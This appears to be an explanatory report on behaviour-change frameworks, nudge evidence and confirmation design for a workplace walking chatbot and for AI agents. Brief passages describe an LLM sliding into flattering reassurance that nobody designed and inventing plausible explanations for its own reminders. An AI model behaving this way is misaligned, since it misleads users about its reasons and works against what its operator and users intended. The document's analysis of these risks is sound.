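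The taxonomy's successor is an ontology, a set of definitions and relations in a form that computers can process. For *The Behaviour Change Technique Ontology*, Marques, Wright and colleagues (2024) collected 282 comments on the taxonomy, revised it and asked outside experts to review the result. The first published version has 281 techniques in 20 groups. Much of the growth comes from finer distinctions, such as splitting the taxonomy's single technique for setting a behavioural goal into setting a goal and agreeing on one with the person.

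The taxonomy lists general social support and emotional support side by side, although emotional support is a kind of social support. The ontology arranges techniques under broader ones, in up to five levels, so researchers can add a technique without asking experts to sort the whole list again. Each technique keeps the same identifier, such as BCIO:007003 for setting a behavioural goal, even if its name changes. The techniques also connect to companion ontologies that describe who delivers a programme, how, in what setting, and through which psychological processes it might work.

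The list's draft definitions described each technique as something "that changes behaviour". Marques and colleagues removed the phrase after ontology specialists objected that a definition should be true of every case, and techniques don't always change behaviour. The change is important for anyone who reads the list as a set of recommendations, because a code records what a programme contained, whether or not it worked.

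Marques and colleagues tested the definitions by having pairs of researchers code published reports independently and comparing the results. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Two researchers who had helped develop the ontology reached 0.82 on 50 papers, and two who had never seen it reached 0.79 on another 50. These are good results, but chat transcripts may be harder to code than journal papers, whose authors have usually tried to describe their methods.

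The ontology's size makes it slow to use. *Linking behaviour change techniques to mechanisms of action* (Zhang, Schenk and colleagues, 2025) reports that it had 285 techniques by September 2025 and describes it as much more time-consuming than the Theory and Techniques Tool, an older online grid. The grid sets 74 techniques from the taxonomy against 26 mechanisms of action, the processes through which a technique might work. Zhang and colleagues matched the grid's entries to the ontology so that people can use both. Researchers are still moving between the taxonomy and the ontology. *Applications of the Behavior Change Wheel in promoting physical activity*, a review of programmes for children and adolescents, lists one 2025 study as using the ontology's wider framework but identifies the study's 26 techniques by their old taxonomy numbers.

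The grid brings the taxonomy closer to a design tool. If employees skip their walk because they doubt they can fit it in, a designer can look up "beliefs about capabilities" and find a link to Problem solving. The links come from researchers' hypotheses in their reports and from expert agreement, so they are informed opinion about how techniques work. A designer would still need a trial to find out whether Problem solving gets employees to take the walk.

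### One brief, three sets of messages

Suppose the employer puts the chatbot in the office messaging system. It can see when employees are free but not what their meetings are about, and it can read the phone step counters of those who agree. The target behaviour is ten minutes of walking between the end of lunch and two o'clock on a working day.

A designer in inspiration mode might pick five of Lockton's cards and write a message for each.

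| Card | Message |
|---|---|
| Kairos: make a suggestion at exactly the right moment | "You're free until 1.15 and it's dry outside. Would you like to go for your walk now?" |
| Habits: build the behaviour into an existing routine | "You usually get a coffee after lunch. The café by the park is five minutes away, so you could walk there for it." |
| Commitment & consistency: get people to commit to a goal | "On Monday you said you'd walk three times this week. Is that still your plan?" |
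| Social proof: show what similar people are doing | "Yesterday 14 of the 22 people using this service walked after lunch." |
| Real-time feedback: show people the effect of what they are doing | "You've been walking for five minutes. Turn round now and you'll make it ten." |

These messages were easy to write, which is the purpose of the cards, but the cards leave a lot undecided. If only three of the 22 people had walked, the Social proof message would show employees that most of their colleagues stay at their desks. The card gives no advice on whether to send that message, change it or wait for a day when more people walk.

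With the Persuasive Systems Design model, the designer has to write the requirement first.

| Principle | Requirement for this chatbot | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction | Offer a route that needs no planning | "Leave by the back door, go once round the pond and come back. It takes ten minutes." |
| Self-monitoring | Show the week's walks whenever the user asks | "You walked on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday, for 31 minutes in total." |
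| Praise | Praise a walk only after the user or the phone has recorded it | "That's your third walk this week. Well done." |
| Verifiability | Give an outside source for every health claim | "The national health service recommends regular walking. Here's its page if you'd like to check." |
| Social facilitation | Show how many colleagues are walking now, without names | "Four of your colleagues are out walking at the moment." |

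A tester can check each line in the middle column, for example by telling the chatbot about an imaginary walk and seeing whether the praise appears. The wording of a requirement can change what the chatbot encourages. Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa ask for praise based on users' behaviour. Valentine, Hinton and colleagues, in *A meta-analysis of persuasive design, engagement, and efficacy in 92 RCTs* (2025), summarise the same principle as praise for using the system. A chatbot built to the second wording could congratulate an employee who chats every day but never walks, which would reward engagement and might not increase walking.

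The taxonomy is for describing a programme that already exists, but a designer can also read through it for ideas.

| Technique | Message |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Goal setting (behaviour) | "How about aiming for a ten-minute walk on three days this week?" |
| 1.4 Action planning | "Which days suit you, and where will you start from?" |
| 1.2 Problem solving | "You've missed the last two Tuesdays. What tends to get in the way?" |
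| 8.7 Graded tasks | "Let's start with five minutes this week and add a little next week." |
| 2.3 Self-monitoring of behaviour | "How long did you walk today? You can note it in your diary here." |

In three of these messages, the chatbot asks for information it needs for the next one, so they suit a conversation better than most of the cards do. This is probably because many of the techniques come from programmes in which a nurse or counsellor talked to people. The codes also make the eventual trial easier to report. Another researcher would learn more from "The chatbot used techniques 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 2.3 and 8.7" than from "the chatbot motivated employees to walk", although the codes leave out the wording, timing and frequency of each message.

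With the ontology, the designer would have to be more precise about the goal. A chatbot that announces a target sets a goal, but agreeing on a goal requires an intervention source, which Marques and colleagues define as a role played by a person, population or organisation. A chatbot is none of these, so a coder would have to decide whether the employee has agreed a goal with the employer through the chatbot or has only accepted one from a program. The difference might matter to employees, particularly if they think their manager will hear about the goal.

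### Where the collections match

The next table compares the collections by what the chatbot does. The matches are approximate because each collection divides the subject for a different purpose.

| What the chatbot does | Design with Intent | Persuasive Systems Design | Technique taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows how much the user has walked | Real-time feedback, Summary feedback | Self-monitoring | 2.2 Feedback on behaviour, 2.3 Self-monitoring of behaviour |
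| Suggests a walk at a good moment | Kairos | Suggestion or reminders, with timing in a postulate | 7.1 Prompts/cues |
| Mentions what colleagues do | Social proof | Social comparison, normative influence | 6.2 Social comparison |
| Praises a completed walk | Rewards | Praise | 10.4 Social reward |
| Sets a target | Challenges & targets | No principle | 1.1 Goal setting (behaviour) |
| Asks for a promise | Commitment & consistency | Postulate only | 1.9 Commitment |
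| Attaches the walk to a routine | Habits | None | 8.3 Habit formation |
| Adapts suggestions to the person | Tailoring | Tailoring, personalisation | None |
| Works out what gets in the way | None | None | 1.2 Problem solving |
| Links to a source for its claims | None | Verifiability | None |
| Does a favour in the hope of a return | Reciprocation | Left out on purpose | None |
| Lets managers see who walks | Surveillance | Rejected | 2.1 Monitoring by others without feedback |

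Even patterns with the same name can differ. In the Persuasive Systems Design model, a heart rate monitor that displays the user's pulse counts as self-monitoring. In the taxonomy, self-monitoring means that people keep track of their own behaviour, for example in a diary. If a program measures the behaviour and tells them the result, that is feedback. The message "You've been walking for five minutes" therefore fits Lockton's Real-time feedback and Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa's self-monitoring, but a coder using the taxonomy would probably record it as feedback (2.2). Someone who gathered every trial of "self-monitoring" would mix diaries, which take effort and attention, with counters that people can ignore.

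The row about managers shows that the three collections have different purposes. Lockton's card is a prompt for designers to consider what happens if people believe someone in authority can see them. Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa exclude surveillance from persuasive systems. The taxonomy has a neutral code for surveillance, since a trial report should mention it whether or not readers approve. A technique's inclusion in the taxonomy therefore doesn't mean that Michie and colleagues recommend it for a workplace.

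Xu and colleagues reviewed 39 studies of social robots that promote healthy behaviour. To classify what the robots did, they combined two of the collections, the 28 principles and an earlier taxonomy of 26 techniques, and added categories for anything neither covered. They ended with 24 strategies in four groups: coaching, counselling, social influence and persuasion-enhancing. Feedback on performance appeared in 23 studies and direct suggestions in 15. One of the added categories was reciprocity, which Lockton had included but Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa had excluded.

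Their list is helpful for chatbot designers because the robots also talk, and 22 of the studies concerned physical activity. But Xu and colleagues excluded chatbots, and they cite experiments in which people complied more readily with a robot in the room than with a character that had no body. Some of a robot's influence may therefore come from its physical presence. The numbers also measure how often researchers used a strategy, not whether it worked.

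### What doesn't carry over to conversation

Some of Lockton's cards depend on physical objects. Angles shows sloping cigarette bins, and Material properties shows rough paving that cyclists feel when they stray from their track. Both patterns work on people who aren't paying attention. A chatbot's message has no slope or texture, and it has no effect until somebody reads it.

A designer could treat the cards as metaphors. The chatbot might offer a button for "I'm going now" and make employees type out a reason for staying in, so that going is the easier answer. This loses the main advantage of the bin, which never interrupts anyone, and it may annoy people who have a good reason not to walk. It would be better to take the cards literally and give them to whoever manages the building. A smooth, dry path from the canteen door would make the walk more comfortable in office shoes, and the chatbot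 would only have to mention the path. The taxonomy also covers this, under code 12.1, Restructuring the physical environment.

Several patterns need a screen, or even a physical object. Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa's "liking" principle is about visual attractiveness, and surface credibility includes a competent look. Lockton's Contrast and Colour associations cards are of little use for a voice assistant. Designers can look for equivalents in tone of voice or word choice, but people may respond to these differently than to a picture. Evidence about the visual version therefore doesn't show whether the spoken one works.

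### What the collections lack

Most patterns describe a single action by the system, but in a conversation the user replies. An employee might respond to the Kairos message with "My knee hurts", "Stop asking me" or nothing at all. The card doesn't help the designer handle any of these responses. The designer has to decide how long the chatbot should wait, whether silence means no, how often it may raise the subject again, and which reply should stop the reminders permanently. A second reminder after "not today" might be reasonable the next day but irritating ten minutes later.

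The collections do have patterns for sequences. Tunnelling, for instance, leads users through a process step by step, but the system controls the sequence. Problem solving comes nearest to real turn-taking, because the chatbot can't continue until the user has described the difficulty. Even so, the code covers only the content of the exchange. Two chatbots could both be coded 1.2 even if one responds to the user's answer and the other asks about the same obstacle three times.

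Memory between conversations raises similar questions. Lockton's What you've done card is about changing people's options according to their past behaviour, and Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa point out that a pedometer user may begin by counting steps and later care more about calories. Both ideas require a record of the user, but neither covers what a chatbot should bring up again or forget. Suppose an employee explains on Tuesday that she missed her walk because her father was in hospital. On Wednesday, "You missed yesterday" would be tactless, and asking after her father might be unwelcome from her employer's software. The chatbot could pause its reminders and delete the reason. Before keeping the reason, it should at least ask her and tell her who can read it.

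Users of a chatbot can also ask why it said something, which people rarely try with a progress bar. The existing patterns cover part of this. Openness is one of Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa's postulates, and verifiability lets a user check a fact. But a link to a health website doesn't answer "Why are you telling me this now?" or "Does my manager see this?" An additional pattern, in the layout that interface designers use, might be:

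- What: tell users, when they ask, why the chatbot sent a message.
- Use when: the chatbot starts conversations or uses personal information to choose what to say.
- Why: people can judge a suggestion better if they know who wants it and what prompted it.
- How: store the reason with each message and answer from that record. Include the operator's aim as well as the immediate trigger.

The chatbot could then answer, "Your calendar was free until 1.15. Your employer set me up to encourage walks after lunch, and it can't see whether you go." The last claim must be true, and that depends more on the employer's database than on the wording.

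### When a pattern becomes an instruction

If the walking chatbot runs on an LLM, each pattern becomes an instruction, such as "When the user has completed a walk, praise it in one sentence". Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026), in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, argue that designers can't control such systems directly and can only guide them through the data and training that shape the model or the prompts and documents it receives.

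The model may therefore follow a pattern unevenly. It might praise an employee for planning a walk, omit the praise when the employee mentions a sore knee, or turn "14 of 22 colleagues" into "nearly everyone". To measure this before launch, the design team could write 20 situations in which the chatbot should give praise and run each one ten times. If praise appears in 170 of the 200 replies, the model follows the instruction 85% of the time. The 30 failures may be scattered, or they may all come from the three situations in which the employee is in pain. In the second case, the average hides the fact that the model consistently omits praise when the employee is in pain, and the team may decide that it was right to talk about the knee first.

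Ordinary code, rather than the model, should send the reminder at the right time, fill in the number of colleagues from a database and stop all messages when an employee opts out. The model can then do what a script does badly, such as discussing why Tuesdays are difficult. The stored reason for each message is especially useful with an LLM, because without it the model can still produce a plausible explanation for a reminder, and the employee can't easily tell that it is a guess.

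Vonschallen and colleagues' Knowledge-based Persuasion Model divides the influences on a system's persuasive behaviour into self-knowledge, user-knowledge and context-knowledge. For the walking chatbot, self-knowledge would include its role and the fact that it isn't a doctor. User-knowledge would include the sore knee, and context-knowledge would include the weather, the routes and guidance on acceptable ways to persuade. Researchers can vary one kind of knowledge at a time and observe how the chatbot's behaviour changes, and then how users respond.

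Used alongside the older collections, the framework helps a designer identify the information a pattern depends on. A model can't choose a good moment without the calendar or suggest a gentler route without knowing about the knee. The framework also suggests that designers could limit manipulation by withholding information the chatbot doesn't need. For example, a chatbot that knows an employee is worried about redundancy could use that worry to get them walking. But Vonschallen and colleagues don't provide a catalogue of messages or conversational moves, so a designer would still need patterns from elsewhere.

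An LLM may also persuade in ways that nobody wrote into its instructions. Developers often train models on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to rate agreement and reassurance favourably. Suppose an employee writes, "I'm too tired to walk today and I feel bad about it," and the chatbot answers, "Don't be hard on yourself, you've earned a rest." The reply matches a card in Lockton's pack, Assuaging guilt, but no designer chose it, and it works against the target behaviour. It may still be kind to someone who is exhausted.

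Vonschallen and colleagues add that a model's personality can shift during an interaction, and that users might find a sudden change manipulative. An encouraging chatbot that turned stern after the third missed walk could give this impression even if its operator never planned the change. Under Fogg's definition, an effect that nobody intended isn't persuasion, but the operator can less easily claim the effect is unintended after seeing it in transcripts and deciding to leave it in.

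The collections are useful for analysing those transcripts as well as planning the chatbot. Two coders could independently mark the techniques in each reply and compare the results with the design. If the plan called for problem solving but the transcripts are mostly praise, the team is testing a different chatbot from the one it designed. The coders would also need a category for replies that fit no existing pattern, as Xu and colleagues did with the robots.

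## Defaults, constraints and confirmation steps

Designers can change what people do without giving them a reason to do it. Several patterns in the Errorproofing lens of Lockton's pack work in this way. An online pharmacy could use five of them for repeat prescriptions:

- Defaults: the order form already has monthly delivery selected.
- Opt-outs: the pharmacy sends the next month's supply unless the customer cancels it.
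- Choice editing: the site offers only pack sizes that match the prescribed dose.
- Interlock: the site won't take payment until the customer has answered a question about allergies.
- Are you sure?: the site asks for confirmation before it cancels a prescription.

Lockton and colleagues explain that designers who use this lens treat any departure from the target behaviour as an error, whatever the user's attitude.

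A default is what happens if the user does nothing, and an opt-out is a default that treats doing nothing as a yes. Defaults are nudges, which change how choices are presented without forbidding any of them or changing incentives much. Choice editing and interlocks are constraints rather than nudges, because they remove an option or block it for a time. Most of the trials below concern nudges, and their results don't carry over to constraints.

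### Why people keep a default

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, draw on earlier research for three explanations, and each predicts something different.

The first is effort. Keeping the default takes no work, so a default should be stronger when switching is harder. Chile used to let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement. If effort matters, more Chileans should have remained donors after the change, even if nobody's opinion of donation had shifted.

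Another explanation is that people take the default as a recommendation. If so, the default's influence should depend on who set it, and making it easier to opt out should matter little. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever designed the choice.

The last is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. People who see the default as something they already have will think about what they would give up by switching. A default should therefore have a stronger effect when the preselected option feels like the status quo. In one study, merely labelling a policy "the status quo" made it more attractive.

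Jachimowicz and colleagues compared the explanations by having two trained coders rate how likely each cause was to have played a part in each of 58 default studies. Defaults had larger effects where the coders thought participants had probably taken the default as a recommendation or felt they already had the option. Effort made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence against it as a cause. Few of the studies had varied effort, none resembled Chile's move from a tick box to a notary, and the ratings were the coders' guesses about what participants had thought.

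The reason a customer keeps a default affects what an operator can conclude from that choice. A customer who keeps monthly delivery because the pharmacist seems to recommend it has made a kind of decision, but one who keeps it because the cancel link is hard to find may not want the delivery.

### How large default effects are

The same 58 studies included 73,675 people, and each compared an opt-out group with an opt-in group. On average, the opt-out group chose the preselected option more often, with an effect size of *d* = 0.68. Where people made a yes-or-no choice, the difference was about 27 percentage points. The results varied a great deal, with a clear positive effect in 46 studies, no clear effect in ten, and a default that backfired in two. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and smaller for environmental choices, perhaps because people have firmer views about the environment.

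Comparing opt-out with opt-in combines the effects of two opposite defaults. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) describes an organ donation experiment that separates them. In it, 82% of participants chose to donate when donation was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. The opt-out default raised the rate by only three percentage points over simply asking, so most of the gap between opt-out and opt-in came from the opt-in default lowering it. If this holds elsewhere, a chatbot that simply asks could get most of the benefit of an opt-out without treating silence as consent.

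### The dispute over the average nudge

Jachimowicz and colleagues could pool only the studies they found, and researchers are more likely to publish successes. This problem became a public dispute after Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 200 studies of all kinds of nudges. After correcting an error, they reported an average effect of *d* = 0.43, with defaults among the stronger techniques. They also found that smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that small studies with disappointing results were missing. They calculated that the true average could be as low as 0.08 if this bias were severe, but they thought the evidence for severe bias was only partial.

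Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Their method combines many models of how results might affect publication and gives most weight to those that predict the data best. The average effect fell to 0.04. For nudges that provide information, such as labels, the data were about 34 times as likely if the average effect was zero as if it was not. For changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the estimate was 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, and the data favoured neither an effect nor its absence. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study, this estimate rose to 0.23 and the data were about three times as likely if there was an effect as if there was not, so the paper's title is too strong for defaults.

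Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They named defaults as an exception to their pessimism, citing Jachimowicz and colleagues, who had used older checks for missing studies. Those checks suggested that, if anything, the missing results were large, but Jachimowicz and colleagues warned that such checks can mislead when results vary as much as theirs did. Defaults probably do work better than most nudges, but 0.68 may be too high.

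A later reply, Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), objects that an average near zero can hide real effects in both directions. The corrected models still imply that true effects vary widely between studies. The positive true effects average 0.26 in Maier and colleagues' model and 0.44 in one of Szaszi and colleagues'. The objection is correct, but these averages are less encouraging than they look because they leave out the negative effects, which a designer can't rule out before running a trial. If true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the positive half averages 0.40 and the negative half −0.40.

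Replication Index more usefully examines the studies behind the average. The largest effect, *d* = 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Many customers finished their main course, so people given the same portion ate nearly the same amount, and dividing the difference between portions by that small spread produced a very large effect size. Measured by calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that combining such different studies makes any average meaningless, with or without a correction. Someone choosing a default delivery date would learn more from a few trials of similar defaults than from the average.

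### How selective publication inflates an average

Suppose that a change to a sign-up page truly raises sign-ups from 20% to 21.5%, and that 100 teams test it with 500 people in each group. By chance, their results scatter around 1.5 points with a standard deviation of about 2.5. A result must reach about 5 points to be statistically significant. Around nine teams get such a result, with an average of 6.1 points, and the other 91 have an average of 1.0. All nine successful teams publish, but only one in ten of the others does, which adds nine more trials. The published average is

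(9 × 6.1 + 9 × 1.0) / 18 = 3.6 points.

This is more than twice the true effect, even though every team reported its result honestly. Selective publication exaggerates effects most when trials are small. If each group had 10,000 people instead, a result of 1.1 points would be significant, about 76 teams would reach it, and the published average would be only 1.7 points.

The numbers in this example are close to real ones. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected every trial run by two American nudge units, teams that test nudges for government agencies. They applied the same selection rules to these trials and to published academic ones, then compared the two groups.

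| | Academic trials | Nudge-unit trials |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Median number of people per nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Average increase in the target behaviour | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

In their 2020 working paper, DellaVigna and Linos estimated that researchers wrote up and published only about one in ten trials that had no significant results. Allowing for this reduced the academic average to 3.2 points. In the final version, they attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. Academics more often spoke to people in person, for instance, while the nudge units relied on letters and emails. The academic average, which covers 26 trials, also falls from 8.7 points to 6.4 without one paper that Data Colada points to. In that study, shoppers learned that organic bananas cost the same as regular ones, and the organic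 share rose from 25% to 76%, but the researchers hadn't assigned shoppers to the control group at random.

The 1.4-point figure is the best available estimate for reminders and clearer letters from a government office, but it doesn't cover defaults. DellaVigna and Linos excluded the one trial that changed a default, and the units were rarely free to change defaults. Even a complete list of trials can give biased results, because a team can still choose which outcomes to report. In *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024) found that the nudge-unit results fitted best with a model in which some unfavourable results were missing, though they call this evidence suggestive. Of the 32 analysis plans they checked from one unit, 28 gave no sample size, so a team could have stopped collecting data when the result looked good.

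Newer syntheses cover more studies but leave the same uncertainty. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and other methods, and found an average effect that fell from 0.17 to 0.06 after correction. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) summarises another synthesis, which covered 14 meta-analyses of nudges. Its average effect was 0.27 before correction for publication bias, 0.29 after one correction and almost exactly zero after another. Structural nudges, including defaults, had the highest estimate, at 0.40, but the difference from other kinds could have been due to chance.

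### What happens after the choice

Most studies of defaults record a choice at one moment, but pension enrolment shows how much can change afterwards. In an early American study, 86% of new employees joined the company plan when enrolment was the default, compared with 50% when they had to sign up.

In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) measured how such policies affected savings at nine firms. Between 2005 and 2011, the firms introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, for new staff only. Choi and colleagues compared about 62,000 people hired in the year after the change with 56,000 hired in the year before. Judged by first-year contributions, as in the early research, the policies would appear to have raised saving by 2.6% of income. When they followed people for longer and counted withdrawals, the increase was 0.6%.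 For someone earning $50,000, that is $300 a year instead of $1,300.

Several things reduced the effect. Employees who had to sign up gradually caught up with those enrolled automatically. Many people left before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and leavers took out 42% of their savings in cash. Only 43% of employees accepted the first automatic increase, and 29% accepted the third. The sample was only nine firms, and about 60% of employees accepted the increases in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. Even at that rate, the effect would still be far below the early estimates.

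Countries with opt-out systems for organ donation similarly have many more registered donors, but this may not lead to more donations. Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared six countries that switched to opt-out with 18 that kept opt-in. Donations after death rose by 1.2 donors per million people, an increase that could easily be chance. Living donors fell by 4.6 per million, or 29%. One possible reason, based on their surveys and experiments, is that people under an opt-out system are more likely to believe there are already enough organs. The size of the fall is uncertain, however, because three of the six countries switched in 2020 or 2021, when the pandemic was disrupting hospitals.

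Defaults are best suited to one-time actions with lasting effects. If an asthma clinic made repeat delivery of inhalers the default, patients would no longer run out, but they would still have to remember each dose.

### Recommendations and defaults in conversation

In a conversation, the default is what happens if the user doesn't reply. If a clinic's chatbot writes "I've booked you in for 10.15 on Tuesday, so tell me if that doesn't suit you", the appointment stands unless the patient objects. If it writes "I'd suggest 10.15 on Tuesday. Shall I book it?", the patient has no appointment until they agree. The second message is a recommendation, but it could influence patients for some of the same reasons as a default.

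| Form | Example | Why people might go along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on silence | The chatbot renews a policy unless the customer objects | Objecting takes effort, and the old policy is the status quo |
| Suggested replies | Buttons for "Renew" and "Renew with extras", but none for "Compare" | Tapping is easier than typing |
| A single recommended option | "For a household like yours, I'd choose the fixed tariff" | It is an explicit recommendation |
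| Order of options | A voice assistant names its partner's hotel first | The listener may accept before hearing the rest |

The trials of defaults compared opt-in with opt-out, mostly without any conversation, so they don't provide a figure for any of the last three forms. A chatbot's recommendation might influence a customer more than a ticked box would, because the customer may have asked for advice and the chatbot can refer to the customer's circumstances. It might also have less influence, because the customer can ask what the alternatives are.

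An energy supplier could measure how much its chatbot's recommendations affect customers' choices. It could take customers who would pay about the same on a fixed or a variable tariff, and choose at random whether the chatbot recommends the fixed one, recommends the variable one or describes both without a preference. If 40% choose the fixed tariff without a recommendation and 60% choose it when the chatbot recommends it, the recommendation has raised that share by 20 percentage points. The supplier should then check how many customers in each group have changed tariff three months later. If many more have changed after a recommendation, the chatbot has been getting people to accept tariffs they didn't want.

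With an LLM, the operator also has to check the chatbot's replies to find out what it is recommending. The model may name one option first in most conversations, or call it "popular", without being instructed to. Code can shuffle the options before the model sees them, but the model may still list them in its usual order.

A recommendation can be open and still work. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, telling people about a nudge doesn't change how much it affects them, but whether they already wanted the option does. *Beyond Standard Defaults* (2026) proposes stating a reason for each default to reduce reactance when people buy green products. A chatbot can easily do this by writing "I've suggested the fixed tariff because you said you wanted predictable bills", and a customer who didn't say that can correct it.

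### Confirming what an agent does

Confirmation steps matter more when the chatbot is an AI agent, which can take actions such as paying for a hotel or deleting a file. The example on Lockton's Are you sure? card is an old British train door with its only handle on the outside. Passengers had to lower the window and reach out to open the door, which gave them time to notice that the train was still moving. A "Yes" button that always appears in the same place takes a fraction of a second to press, and someone who presses it many times a day may stop reading the text above it.

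An agent that asks for approval less often could help users catch more mistakes, if they read more of the requests. Suppose an agent asks 50 times a week, and one request is a mistake, such as deleting the only copy of a report. If the user reads one request in ten, the chance of catching the mistake is 10%. If the agent asks only before it spends money or deletes something permanently, which happens five times a week, and the user reads four in five of those requests, the chance rises to 80%. These reading rates are invented, and an operator would need to measure the real ones.

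The approval rate doesn't show whether users read the requests, since someone who approves 49 out of 50 may have read all of them or none. A better test is to give volunteers an agent in a practice account and include some requests they ought to refuse, such as a payment to the wrong hotel. The share they refuse shows how well the confirmation step works. Varying the number of harmless requests would show whether frequent questions make people careless.

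Making the step slower, for example by requiring users to type the hotel's name for every booking, may also make them give up on bookings they wanted. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) reports an average effect of *d* = 0.67 for making an option less convenient, although this rests on only five results and the true figure could be anywhere from 0.14 to 1.19. Extra effort does seem to put people off, but a good confirmation step has to prevent mistakes without discouraging correct actions.

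The other Errorproofing patterns can reduce the number of questions an agent asks. An agent that moves deleted files to a folder for 30 days doesn't need to ask about each one, because the user can restore them. A spending limit is a form of choice editing that works even when nobody is paying attention. A conditional warning appears only when something is unusual, such as a price higher than the one the user saw earlier.

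For the requests that remain, "Pay £184 to the Station Hotel? You can't get a refund" gives the user more to check than "Shall I go ahead?" The amount and the name should come from the payment itself. If the model writes the request from memory, it could ask about one hotel and pay another. An interlock in ordinary code can hold the payment until the user approves those exact details. The confirmation also needs a safe default. On Lockton's Defaults card, pressing Enter at a software licence screen opens more information instead of agreeing. Likewise, an agent that gets no answer should make no payment and leave the file where it is.

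## Goals, feedback and reminders, on screens and from chatbots

Designers usually combine several patterns into a loop for actions that people must repeat, such as using an inhaler twice a day. The user sets a goal, plans when and where to act, and records what happens. The system compares the record with the goal, prompts the user at a suitable moment, and helps the user change the goal or the plan if either isn't working. Fitness apps run this loop on a screen, and a coaching chatbot can run it in conversation.

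### Six steps and how they fail

The table follows someone who wants to walk more.

| Step | On a screen | From a chatbot | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a goal | She picks 7,000 steps a day from a menu | It asks how much she walks now and what she'd like to manage | The goal is too hard, or she doesn't care about it |
| Plan | She puts a walk in the calendar for 12.30 on Tuesday | It asks which days suit her and what she'll do if it rains | Tuesday's meeting overruns |
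| Record | A wristband counts her steps | It asks how far she got | She stops wearing the band or answering |
| Compare | A ring on the screen is 60% full | It tells her she has done two of her three walks | After a bad week she avoids looking |
| Prompt | A notification appears at 12.25 | It suggests a route and offers a later time | She is busy, or no longer notices the messages |
| Adjust | The app lowers next week's target | It asks what got in the way and proposes a shorter walk | The goal stays the same and she misses it again |

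*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on the first two steps. Goals work best when they are realistic, challenging enough and meaningful to the person. Because people often don't act on their intentions, many systems also ask them to plan when, where and how they will act. The designer knows when to send a prompt if the plan is "I'll walk round the park at half past twelve on Tuesday" rather than "I'll walk more".

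Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, distinguish "pull" features, which wait for the user to open them, from "push" features, which the system starts. Progress charts are pull features, and so is a chatbot that only answers questions. They depend on people remembering them and realising they need help. Push features such as notifications require neither, but they interrupt. People may abandon an app that interrupts them too often, and after seeing many similar messages they may stop noticing them. Qian and colleagues therefore advise designers to drop any prompt that doesn't change behaviour enough to justify the trouble it causes.

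The effect of an app's prompts is hard to judge from its own records. Suppose an app sends 100 prompts to go for a walk. Forty arrive while the user is driving, in a meeting or already out walking. She reads half of the other 60 and takes a walk after 12 of them, but she would have taken eight of those walks anyway, so the prompts produced only four extra walks. The app records all 12, and working out how many were extra requires comparing these moments with similar ones when the app sent nothing.

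### Testing one prompt at a time

A micro-randomised trial makes that comparison. Everyone in the trial has the app, and researchers repeatedly randomise whether it sends a prompt. An ordinary trial randomises each person only once, to get the app or not.

Qian and colleagues explain the method with HeartSteps, a phone app that encouraged sedentary adults to move more. *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data* (2024) describes the first trial, in which 37 people took part for 42 days. Each participant chose five times of day when a suggestion might be useful. At each time, the app randomly suggested a walk of two to five minutes (a 30% chance), suggested a minute or two of movement to break up sitting (30%), or sent nothing (40%). A wristband counted their steps.

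The app sent nothing to people who were already walking, and researchers using this design also rule out prompts at dangerous moments, such as while someone is driving. The main outcome was the number of steps taken in the 30 minutes after each decision. Five decisions a day for 37 people over 42 days give up to 7,770 half-hours to compare, so a small group can provide a lot of information about a single prompt.

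According to *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018), suggestions to walk significantly increased steps in the following half-hour. Suggestions to break up sitting had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. A conventional trial of the whole app would have measured the two kinds of message together, so the designers wouldn't have known which to keep.

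In an invented example, people average 300 steps in the half-hour after a walking suggestion and 250 when the app sends nothing, so the suggestion adds 50 steps. That 50 may be an average of 90 in the first week and 10 in the last, which would suggest that people have stopped responding. Researchers can also compare the effect on weekdays and weekends, or on people who have just been sitting and people who haven't.

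Statisticians call the difference a causal excursion effect. For a given decision time *t* it is

average of [*Y*(prompt at *t*) − *Y*(no prompt at *t*)],

where *Y* is the number of steps in the next half-hour and the average covers people who are available for a prompt. Everything before *t* stays as the trial arranged it. HeartSteps users received up to three suggestions a day on average, so the result describes one suggestion to people who are used to about that many. It may not hold for an app that sends ten.

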